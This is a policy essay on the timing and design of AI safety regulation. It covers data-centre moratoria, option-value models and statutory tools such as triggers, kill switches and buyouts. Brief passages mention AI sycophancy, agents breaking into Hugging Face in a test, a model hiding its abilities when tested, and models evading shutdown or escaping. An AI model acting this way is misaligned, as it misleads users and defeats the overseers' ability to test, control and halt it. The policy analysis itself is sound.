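Local governments have done more than Congress to restrict the build-out. The research project Data Center Watch counted $64 billion of US data-centre projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025, after residents objected to a proposed data centre, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting new data-centre proposals for a year. That month the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project that would have needed the city's water.

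Residents object to data centres mainly because of noise, water use and electricity costs, so local moratoria on them are not AI safety rules. But the moratoria show that voters can defeat rich companies. They also fit the hypothesis in one respect, because they usually stop new construction and leave working data centres alone. A council gives up future tax revenue when it rejects a proposal, but if it closed a working data centre it would lose money already in its budget, and the owner would probably sue.

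Maine offers the clearest example of a project in progress blocking a rule. In April 2026 its legislature passed a temporary ban on new data centres of 20 megawatts or more, which would have been the first statewide moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, saying she would have signed it if it had exempted a data centre planned for a former paper mill in the town of Jay. Money already spent on the project was probably only part of the reason. Jay had lost its largest employer when the mill closed, and a governor might protect new jobs there even if the developer had spent nothing.

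### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Politicians can cast the same vote for different reasons, and they often have more than one. But each explanation leads to a different prediction about what would change people's minds.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk investment | Companies accept a rule for new systems but fight the same rule for existing ones | Companies with little sunk capital fight just as hard |
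| Competition with China | Opposition falls once China accepts the same limits and inspectors can check them | Opposition stays the same after such an agreement |
| Belief in light regulation | The same politicians oppose safety rules in industries with little investment | They regulate those industries readily |
| Doubt about the risks | Opposition falls after a serious accident or clear test results | Opponents accept the risk but still reject the rule |
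| Ordinary lobbying | Legislators' votes follow donations, whatever the donors have built | Donors with more sunk capital win more, dollar for dollar |

Votes in Congress have so far been too lopsided to show whether the barrier exists. When 99 of 100 senators vote the same way, researchers cannot tell whether senators from states with many data centres behave differently. A closer vote on a safety rule would be more useful, but a simple comparison between states would still mislead, because companies choose to build where politicians already welcome them.

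A better comparison would be between a county whose council approved a data centre by a single vote and a similar county whose council rejected one by a single vote. If the first county's representative later became more hostile to AI safety rules than the second's, the investment would be a plausible cause. Researchers would need many such pairs, but local disputes over data centres are now common enough to provide some.

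Lobbying by lenders could provide another test of whether sunk capital drives opposition to safety rules. A venture capitalist may oppose a rule to protect past investments or to preserve the chance of enormous future profits, and would make the same arguments in either case. A bondholder gains almost nothing if an AI company becomes ten times as valuable, and wants only to be repaid with interest. If insurers, bond funds and the owners of leased data centres began to lobby against safety rules, the most likely reason would be to protect money already committed.

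## When is it worth making rules before the risks are well understood?

Even a legislator who is not influenced by the industry can oppose an AI safety rule, because a later legislature may know better which rules are worth having. Economists have studied the choice between acting now and waiting since the 1970s, mostly for environmental policy. In their models, waiting has value if it brings new information and the choice stays open in the meantime.

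### What waiting is worth

Suppose a government is deciding whether to turn a forest into farmland worth $120 million. The forest is worth $200 million if it contains plants useful for medicine and $20 million if it does not. The two cases are equally likely, so the forest is worth $110 million on average, and a government that had to decide today would clear it. But if a one-year survey would show whether the plants are there, the government could wait, then keep the forest if they are and clear it if they are not. That is worth $160 million on average. Even if the lost year of farming costs $5 million, waiting is worth $35 million more than clearing the forest today.

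Economists call this gain from waiting option value, or quasi-option value in environmental economics. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* says it requires uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and a chance to learn by waiting. If nobody was going to survey the forest, waiting would gain nothing. The gain can also be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the OECD describes, option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world.

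Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) shows that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefits of an activity, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. This favours early rules, because going ahead with the activity is the irreversible step. But Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) points out that a mistaken policy can be irreversible too. If a power company installs a scrubber and scientists later find the pollution harmless, the company cannot get its money back.

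Pindyck (2001) works through an example in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A government can spend $2 billion to end some pollution, either now or in ten years. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability, and a government that has waited will act only if it is $30.

Waiting is better than acting now by about $87 million, although ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now because the policy would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm. Waiting saves an expected $1.33 billion, because the government postpones the spending and may never need it, while the extra pollution costs $1.24 billion. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, the extra pollution costs $1.49 billion, and acting now is better.

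Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this example, even though the worst case is worse. If the harm could turn out to be $0 or $40 a ton, waiting is better by $506 million. The worst case does not count against waiting because Pindyck's government always acts on bad news. A real government might not, especially if companies had sunk a lot of money in the meantime. With the original figures, acting now is better if the government has less than about an 85% chance of acting on bad news.

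The result also changes if the government can cancel the policy. In the same example, acting now is better if cancelling after ten years would recover more than about three-quarters of the cost. AI safety testing is closer to this case than scrubbers are, because much of its cost is salaries and computing time, spending that ends when the rule does.

In Pindyck's earlier paper, the government can act at any time, and uncertainty doubles the level of harm at which it should act, from $16 a ton to $32. Acting commits it to the whole cost, whereas waiting another month adds only a month of pollution. This reasoning suits harm that builds up slowly, but not the release of a dangerous model's weights, where a rule that comes a day late may be useless.

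### A model of adopting a dangerous technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to technologies such as AI. Their model has four main assumptions:

1. Every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster.
2. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, it harms every sector that is still using it, and the harm is greater the more capable the technology has become.
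3. Some sectors cannot switch back after a disaster.
4. People become more confident that the technology is safe as years pass without a disaster.

A sector should switch to the new technology when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back.

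In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, the disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. The harm would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

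Surprisingly, faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. This is because its potential harm also grows faster, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of them. If the harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption instead.

The figures of 40 and 60 years come from an example in which the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so they are not forecasts for AI. At 2.6% growth, the new technology is only about 6% better after ten years. Given these assumptions, even the safest sector should wait about 18 years under the formula. A hospital would have a stronger reason to use an AI system now if the system already did a job much better than the old method.

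Companies in the model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. A tax could correct this. Suppose a disaster would do harm worth three times a sector's output, and companies would bear a third of it. At 2.6% growth, the right tax would start at about 71% of the sector's output and fall to about 12% after 40 years without a disaster. A regulator would rarely know enough to set such a tax for every sector.

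The government could keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give the example of keeping AI out of nuclear plants until companies have shown in less dangerous industries that they can control it.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate regardless of how much they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose AI brings $10 billion of benefits in each of two periods but does $40 billion of harm in each if it is dangerous. If use reveals nothing, AI is worth adopting only if the chance of danger is below 25%. If the first period reveals any danger and people can then stop, the limit rises to 40%, because they avoid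 the second period's harm. If they cannot stop, the limit for full adoption is again 25%, although Gans finds that limited use may still be worthwhile as a way to learn.

People learn about AI's risks both from using it and from testing it. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's excessive flattery, which became obvious in use, but its agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. In a commentary, Gans (2024) recommends looking for ways to make AI adoption more reversible, which would help in either case. But if the first sign of danger could be a catastrophe, trying the technology is too risky, however much people would learn from it.

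### A two-period example

Neither Acemoglu and Lensman nor Gans explains why a sector might be unable to switch back. One possible reason is political. In a simple model that includes it, a legislature can act in period 1, when nobody knows whether a danger is real, or wait until period 2, when everybody knows.

- The danger is real with probability p.
- An early rule costs c whether or not the danger is real.
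- The early rule is well aimed with probability a, in which case it prevents the harm. If it is badly aimed, the legislature faces the same situation as if it had waited.
- If the legislature waits and the danger is real, it passes a later rule with probability q, and the retrofit costs R. If that rule fails to pass, the harm costs H.

Waiting therefore has an expected cost of p × [qR + (1 − q)H]. An early rule costs c and removes a share a of that expected cost, so acting early is better when

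c < p × a × [qR + (1 − q)H]

Suppose c is 10, p is 0.2, R is 30 and H is 200. If an early rule is certain to be well aimed, acting early is better when q is below about 0.88. If the rule has only a 50% chance of being well aimed, that threshold falls to about 0.59.

| Chance that a later rule passes (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of acting early, a = 1 | Expected cost of acting early, a = 0.5 |
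|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 7.7 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 0.80 | 12.8 | 10 | 16.4 |
| 0.60 | 19.6 | 10 | 19.8 |
| 0.30 | 29.8 | 10 | 24.9 |

Sunk capital can raise R or lower q. The owner of the $10 billion data centre described earlier would lose three times as much from a rule adopted after opening as from one adopted before construction, the same ratio as R to c here. If R rose to 60, a well-aimed early rule would be better even if a later rule were certain to pass, because 0.2 × 60 is 12.

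Nobody has measured q for AI. In most of the older industries described earlier, governments acted only after a disaster, so q may be low while the evidence of danger is still indirect.

The model's most important omission is harm during the wait. If a real danger also did 20 units of harm before period 2, a well-aimed early rule would be better than waiting at any q below 1, and an early rule with a 50% chance of being well aimed would be better at any q below about 0.71.

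The model also assumes that the truth becomes clear in period 2, before the main harm. If the harm itself is the first clear evidence, the legislature gains nothing by waiting. Other assumptions favour acting early. For instance, the model assumes that a badly aimed early rule does no damage beyond its cost, and that the legislature can start again as if it had never passed one. People who want to wait dispute this assumption in particular.

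### The case for waiting

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) think legislators are much more likely to go wrong by acting rashly than by waiting too long. One danger is that legislators will regulate the wrong thing. Bryan and Teodoridis point out that the first draft of the EU's AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models.

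The EU later added duties for general-purpose models, some of which depended on how much computing power a developer used for training. Leicht recounts in *A Moving Target* that the technology then changed again. Developers began to improve results by giving models more computing time to answer each request, which a limit based on training does not cover. In July 2025 he wrote that if the US government asked him for an ideal AI policy, he could not give a very strong answer.

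This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, for which a may be well below 0.5. It is weaker against rules that do not depend on how AI works. Thieves will want a valuable model however its developer trained it, and employees may need legal protection to report dangers whatever the technology. Leicht himself supports whistleblower protection, reporting duties and outside evaluations. He also warns that a new technique could suddenly increase AI's abilities before legislators saw any effects on jobs or the economy that might alert them.

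But he has a political objection to relying on such small measures. A politician who hears that AI is the riskiest technology ever, but that the remedy is a reporting duty, may doubt the warning. A small early rule could also let legislators feel they had dealt with the problem, which would lower q for a stricter rule.

Dickinson and Frazier's second concern is that statutes are hard to repeal. An early rule can therefore cause lock-in as well as prevent it. For example, California adopted a furniture flammability rule that became, in effect, a national standard. Manufacturers filled furniture with flame retardants, and people understood the health harms only later. Early nuclear regulation may have had a similar effect. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", which helped light-water reactors dominate the industry. Bryan and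 Teodoridis write that even at the time, experts did not consider light-water reactors the most promising design for safety or efficiency.

Suppose the early rule's cost of 10 in the two-period example is 2 a year for five years. If the legislature cannot repeal the rule for 20 years, it costs 40, and with the other numbers unchanged, acting early is never better than waiting.

But some statutes are easier to change than others. The EU postponed parts of its AI Act within two years of adopting it, partly because companies had complained. A rule that burdens rich companies has powerful opponents, so it may be easier to repeal than one that some of those companies profit from. The lack of a rule can also last a long time. The United States exempted existing chemicals from review for 40 years.

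Early rules can also protect large companies from competition. A $5 million safety test would cost 0.1% of yearly revenue for a company with $5 billion in revenue, but 25% for a start-up with $20 million. Legislators can exempt small developers, as California did for most duties in SB 53, but the exemption becomes unsafe if small developers can train dangerous models. A late rule also favors established companies if it exempts existing products.

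The most serious harm from early rules may be the loss of benefits that people never see, such as a medicine that researchers discover five years later than they could have. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that companies already invest too little in innovation because others capture much of its value. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Fewer patents don't necessarily mean fewer treatments, so the loss to patients is unclear, but a badly designed AI rule could plausibly do more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent. The loss depends on the rule, since a three-month test delays a medicine by at most three months, while a halt to training could delay it by years.

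Many politicians also fear that rules would let another country take the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that such leads do not last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If so, a country gains little by giving up safety rules for speed. But the same figures suggest that one country's rules would delay a dangerous capability only briefly, unless other countries adopted them too.

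Dickinson and Frazier would rely mostly on courts instead of new statutes. Courts can apply existing law on negligence, defective products and defamation to AI, including systems already in use, so companies would have no new law to block. Bryan and Teodoridis also prefer liability to early bans in most cases. However, the evidence on implants complicates this position because it concerns liability's effect on innovation.

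Liability also works badly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. It would take the risk for a profit of $1 billion. Bryan and Teodoridis do accept early restrictions for "specific, foreseeable, and preventable harms".

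Waiting to regulate has option value only while governments can still act on what they learn. The case for waiting therefore does not support a ten-year moratorium on state regulation, which would keep states from doing so. Leicht opposed the moratorium proposed in 2025 for this reason, even though he thought it was too early for comprehensive regulation.

### Which AI rules need to come first

A rule is worth making early if it would cost little, is likely to target the right problem, and would be much harder to adopt or apply later. It can wait if companies could comply quickly at any time and the harm in the meantime would be small and reversible.

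| Rule | What would happen if it came later | When it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious incidents | Legislators would miss the evidence they are waiting for | Now |
| Power to inspect developers and order a halt | The government might have to create it during an emergency | Now |
| Protection of models against theft | Nobody could recover a stolen copy | Before training |
| Testing of open-weight models | Nobody could recall the published copies | Before publication |
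| Security features in chips and buildings | Retrofits would be expensive or impossible | Before manufacture or construction |
| Limits on emotionally attached use by children | Companies could change the service quickly, but harm and attachment would grow | Soon |
| Detailed accuracy standards for recruitment software | Companies could usually update the software, but some applicants would suffer unfair decisions | After experts agree how to measure accuracy |
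| Format of labels on AI-made images | Older images would lack the label | Can wait |

Incident reporting deserves priority even if the danger turns out to be small, because legislators would learn what goes wrong in practice while they wait to make other rules. That would improve their chance of targeting the next rule well. The benefit depends on an agency having enough staff to read the reports. Dickinson and Frazier warn that when nobody can evaluate companies' paperwork, the public gets only the appearance of oversight.

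Pre-release tests would come too late for some dangers. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that someone could steal or leak a dangerous model while its developer is still testing it. A sufficiently capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. The think tank therefore wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to develop, and to require safety guarantees before development begins.

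The argument about theft is a strong reason for security rules before training, but a weaker reason for banning particular kinds of system. Better security might solve the problem at a lower cost, and legislators could easily ban the wrong kind.

Limits on large training runs are the hardest rules to classify. They are expensive and may be poorly targeted, but they would be much harder to impose after companies had built data centres for bigger runs. Suppose a limit costs 100, ten times as much as the rule in the two-period example, and that p is 0.2, a and q are both 0.5, and R is still 30. Adopting the limit early is then worthwhile only if H is above 1,970, almost ten times the harm in the original example. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone will consider H far larger than that, while someone who expects ordinary accidents will not, so they could disagree about adopting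 the limit now even if they agreed on every argument about option value and sunk capital.

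## How can a rule be written now so that it still binds later?

A limit on AI training may be badly aimed if lawmakers set it early, but if they wait, it may never pass. Collingridge's answer to this dilemma was to choose technologies and decisions that people can correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling explain that he judged a decision by how quickly people would discover a mistake and how much it would cost to fix. When nobody knew that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because they leave less money sunk. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones. A company that adds ten small data centres one at a time can stop after the third, while half of one giant data centre is of little use.

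Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners assume demand will grow, so they build extra power stations just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand grows and the forecast looks right. AI companies that build ahead of demand and then cut prices to fill their data centres could start a similar circle. Genus and Stirling infer from his work that governments should avoid subsidies and tax breaks for favoured technologies, which would be an argument against the tax breaks many American states offer data centres.

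Organisations that use AI can keep their own options open. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) lists several, including moving to another provider, returning to a simpler process, and ending one application while keeping the service it supported. A hospital, for example, could keep staff who can schedule operations without AI. But someone with power over its contracts must also be required to respond to evidence of harm, because an advisory panel has little effect if nobody has to answer it.

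This advice comes late for AI companies that have already signed 15-year leases, but legislators still have at least six ways to write rules that are harder to escape.

### Duties that start at a trigger

A legislature can adopt a strict duty now that applies only if a specified event happens. AI companies use this structure in their own safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example in which a developer would add security measures, limits on use and real-time monitoring if its model could meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Holden Karnofsky formalised these "if-then commitments" and argued that they let people prepare for a danger without agreeing on whether it is imminent.

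Since 1991, US banking law has had triggers that require regulators to take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital (roughly, what it owns minus what it owes) falls through fixed levels. More than 300 banks still failed between 2007 and mid-2011, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through this process after 2008 and then failed cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, the losses were about as large as at failed banks that had not gone through it.

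The trigger came too late because a bank's capital usually falls only after its loans have gone bad. GAO recommended that regulators consider earlier warning signs, but the regulators did not add any to the triggers. Silicon Valley Bank then grew by 198% in two years and failed in 2023. By February 2026 Congress had still not required earlier triggers, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024).

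For AI, a trigger based on deaths or damage would have the same fault. Testing what a model can do gives an earlier signal, but the results can be hard to interpret. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to develop stronger safeguards, which it activated in May 2025. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not call them safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available.

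Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. It blamed ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. A company could not rewrite a statute this way, but it would still be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a statutory threshold. Legislators could reduce this problem by applying the duty unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it added safeguards in cases where it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

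Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but a threshold based on it is also easier to get around. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques for building a highly capable model below a training compute threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability, including evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had criticised an earlier OpenAI proposal for specifying pre-emption in far more detail than thresholds, measurements or assessors. A law written that way could block state rules immediately, while the federal duties took effect only at a threshold that nobody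 knew how to measure.

### Exemptions that expire

A rule can give existing systems until a set date to comply, so that their owners have time to recover their investment. But Congress relaxed such deadlines for train control and the 737 MAX after companies warned of shutdowns or cancellations as the dates approached. The EU has already moved some of the transition dates in its AI Act.

US hazardous-waste law has a more durable version. In 1976 Congress gave EPA 18 months to write the main rules, and EPA missed the deadline. It then missed a series of court deadlines and asked for two more years, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused in *State of Ill. v. Gorsuch* (1981). In 1984 Congress added "hammers", which Hill (1991), in *An Overview of RCRA*, describes as very strict standards that would take effect if EPA failed to write its own. The hammer for burying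 untreated waste was a ban. Because of the hammers, companies that had gained from delay now needed EPA to finish on time.

EPA had until 8 May 1990 to set treatment standards for all the wastes the law already covered, under threat of an automatic ban, and it issued the last major rule on time. It had six months for each waste it added later, with no automatic ban if it was late. EPA acknowledges in *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* that it missed those deadlines and that an environmental group sued. The difference suggests that the threat of an automatic ban works, although EPA also had far more time for the first group.

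An AI law could exempt older models until 2029, then ban companies from offering them if the regulator had not yet written a test. The ban would be credible if it covered only a few old models with good substitutes. If it covered every model that hospitals and businesses used, Congress would probably repeal it before it took effect.

A fee for each extra year of an exemption is easier to carry out than a ban. If an exemption saves an owner $1 billion a year, a five-year extension is worth $5 billion. If the owner has to pay $0.8 billion for each extra year, the extension is worth only $1 billion, so the owner has less reason to lobby for it. The owner could lobby against the fee too, but legislators would then have to defend giving up public money. For data centres, the exemption could also end whenever the owner replaces the chips, which is the cheapest time for a retrofit.

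### Building in the means of later change

A rule can require companies to install a control now and leave the decision to use it for later. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, for instance after a model evaded a shutdown order or caused at least ten deaths, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Fines could reach $20 million a day. OpenAI's Control Room shows that a company can build such a control for research jobs.

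Chips could have a similar control in their firmware, the software built into the hardware. If a chip accepts only firmware that the maker has signed with a secret key, the maker can add a restriction after the sale. An owner could refuse the update, so the chip would also need a licence that expired every few months unless the owner installed the latest version. Anyone who stole the maker's key could remove the restriction from many chips at once.

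The United States has required built-in controls before. A 1994 law made phone companies design their networks so that police with a court order could listen to calls, and authorised $500 million to help adapt existing equipment. The companies complied later than Congress had planned, but police kept their access as networks became digital. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers had broken into several phone companies, and reportedly into their wiretap systems. Attackers would also target a halt system for AI, and might use it to disrupt hospitals or disable it before a model escaped.

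Governments may also never use the control. From 2009 Britain required large new power stations to leave space for carbon-capture equipment, but none of those stations had installed it by 2025. Foreign customers could object to the control even if it is never used. POLITICO notes that the US secretary of state had asked diplomats to counter talk of a "kill switch" on American technology after sudden White House restrictions on new models.

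### Powers to inspect, with limits left for later

A government that does not yet know which limits it wants can first create an agency to find out. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers above a computing threshold to have their systems tested before release. The Department of Energy would run the programme and draw up a plan for permanent oversight, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

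The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed outside assessors. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company used only internally. Developers would have 72 hours to report serious incidents. But a commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that the bill gives officials no power to demand documents after a report and no money to run the system.

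The commentary compares two accident investigators. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, can compel evidence and has operated under a statute for almost sixty years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created by executive order in 2022, could not compel evidence. A departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating the phone-company break-ins. Two cases cannot prove that the statute made the difference. The transportation board may also have lasted because airlines want passengers to believe that someone investigates crashes properly.

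An agency with broad inspection powers can still fail if the legislature treats its reports as a substitute for limits. It can also fail if it needs evidence of danger before it can order tests, as EPA did with existing chemicals.

### Money set aside in advance

Owners have less reason to fight a retrofit when they have already saved the money for it. American reactor owners, for example, must build up funds to dismantle their plants. When Vermont Yankee closed in December 2014, its fund held about $665 million, against an estimated cost of $1.24 billion. The owner planned to let the money grow for decades, which the rules allowed. But the fund was large enough to attract a buyer, and in 2019 the owner sold the plant to a company that promised to finish most of the work by 2030.

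A company's promise to pay is less secure than cash. Several coal states let big mining companies guarantee the restoration of mined land with only their own finances as backing. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody had roughly $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

The owner of the $10 billion data centre could pay $100 million a year into a locked fund. After five years, the fund could cover a $500 million security refit without reducing the owner's future earnings, because the money would already be sunk. This works only if the owner cannot get the money back when no refit is needed. Otherwise the refit still costs the owner $500 million, and it has as much reason to resist as before. But a fund that never returns money is in effect a tax, so companies would fight harder against creating it.

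Compulsory insurance pays for accidents instead of retrofits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor owners to buy insurance. They must now also contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which makes about $16 billion available. An insurer that might have to pay for an AI accident would want to inspect its customers and might support safety rules. But the Act also limits the nuclear industry's liability. Congress planned this protection for ten years but has renewed the Act repeatedly, most recently in 2024 for another 40.

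### Paying owners to stop

Germany paid some owners to close their coal plants. From 2020, owners of hard-coal plants bid the price they would accept for closing, and the government chose the lowest bids relative to emissions. The first auction paid €317 million to close 4.8 gigawatts of capacity, including a large plant near Hamburg that had opened only in 2015. The maximum price fell in later rounds, and owners who waited risked being ordered to close without compensation. For plants that burn lignite, a dirtier coal, the government negotiated with the owners and promised two companies up to €4.35 billion. Critics argued that rising carbon prices would have closed many of these plants anyway.

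For AI, a government could buy exempt chips or pay their owners to stop using them for training. The cost would fall quickly as the chips lost value. If a set of chips cost $3 billion and lost a fifth of its original price each year, paying the owner for the remaining value after three years would cost $1.2 billion. But companies that expected payment might buy more chips first, so the government should pay only for chips installed before it announced the scheme.

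Payment at closure also avoids the risk that a later government will stop yearly compensation. An owner that has taken the money and dismantled the plant has little reason to lobby for reopening. Germany brought some coal plants back from reserve when Russian gas ran short in 2022, so a buyout that leaves the equipment intact is easier to reverse.

### Making lenders price future rules

Investors who expect a safety rule can charge for the risk before they commit their money. A government could require lenders to publish what they would lose under several possible rules, such as compulsory testing, a 20% cut in computing or a halt to large training runs. If lenders saw a 1% chance each year of a halt that would cost them 30% of what they were owed, they would need about 0.3 percentage points more interest, or $24 million in the first year on an $8 billion loan. A developer whose building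 could easily serve other customers would borrow at a lower rate, which would give developers a financial reason to design such buildings.

Lenders are poorly prepared for this. Palladium, a political magazine, reports that lenders negotiate every AI data-centre deal from scratch, without standard contracts or ratings. The risks it lists include obsolete chips, export controls and dependence on a few customers, but not safety rules.

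Financial regulators have tried something similar for climate transition risk, the risk of losses as governments and markets move away from fossil fuels. In 2017 an international task force recommended that companies and lenders disclose this risk and test their plans against different scenarios. France had already required insurers, pension funds and asset managers, but not banks, to report on it from 2016. *Showing Off Cleaner Hands* (Mésonnier and Nguyen, 2021) found that investors under the French rule cut their holdings of fossil-fuel companies' securities by about 40% compared with other investors.

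Bank lending seems to have changed less. Ehlers, Packer and de Greiff (2022), in *The Pricing of Carbon Risk in Syndicated Loans*, found that banks charged high-emission companies more after the Paris climate agreement of 2015. They considered the extra charge low for the risk. Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez (2024), in *Business as Usual*, found that banks that had voluntarily promised to reach net-zero emissions cut lending to polluting industries no more than other banks did. Disclosure rules are also vulnerable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted one for climate risk in March 2024, suspended it within weeks because of lawsuits, and stopped defending it a year later.

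Disclosure would probably work less well for AI. A bank can look up a company's emissions and multiply them by a possible carbon price, but no comparable figure exists for a possible AI safety rule, so companies might publish the same vague warning every year. Still, a lender that had charged extra for the risk of a halt could hardly tell a court that the halt had upset its reasonable expectations. It could, however, lobby against the rule and cite its published loss estimate.

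### What happens at the deadline

A legislature usually cannot stop its successors from repealing a law, but it can write the law so that the rule takes effect unless they act. In the United States, opponents would then need the support of both houses of Congress and usually the president to block the rule.

| Design | If legislators do nothing | How opponents could still weaken it |
|---|---|---|
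| Trigger | The duty starts once someone establishes the trigger | Dispute the measurement |
| Expiring exemption | The exemption ends | Threaten disruption and ask for a new date |
| Built-in control | The control stays in place | Fight any order to use it |
| Power to inspect | The agency keeps its power | Cut its budget or staff |
| Locked fund | The money stays available | Underestimate the cost, so that the fund is too small |
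| Buyout | Dismantled equipment stays out of use | Hold out for a higher price |

Inspection powers and built-in controls are the most likely to survive because they cost companies little, but they do not limit anything by themselves. An expiring exemption can impose a limit, but it gives every affected company a reason to demand a delay at the same time.

Staggered deadlines would divide companies over whether to grant extensions. Suppose ten companies must each spend $500 million on retrofits. With a single deadline, all ten gain from an extension. If two must comply each year, six have paid after three years, and they would object to letting four competitors off. The law could also limit extensions to individual companies that show real progress. And if a company that misses its deadline must restrict its service instead of closing it, its threat that enforcement would cut off hospitals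 is less believable.

### Commitments that would be hard to correct

A rule that is hard to repeal can also preserve a mistake. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that regulators must be able to tighten controls adopted under deep uncertainty, loosen them or change their scope. The FRONTIER Act would not fully allow this. It would cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a Commerce Department official would review that threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model below the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. *Congress moves at tech pace* recommends letting the official lower the threshold, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends that any threshold in an audit law be changeable.

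Pre-emption could be even harder to correct. The commentary warns that if a court struck down the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties, the Act's ban on similar state rules could remain, and then neither federal nor state law would require the reports. Congress could prevent this by including a sentence that ends the ban whenever the federal duties lapse.

Hammers carry a similar risk because Congress has to write the fallback standard years before it applies. Congress accepted that risk for hazardous waste after EPA had delayed for years, but a detailed AI test written in 2027 could be useless by 2030. A safer statute would establish the agency, its access to companies and the expiry dates, and leave tests and thresholds to regulations that the agency must review every year. This flexibility would also let the agency weaken a test under pressure from companies, so the statute should require it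 to publish its evidence before doing so.
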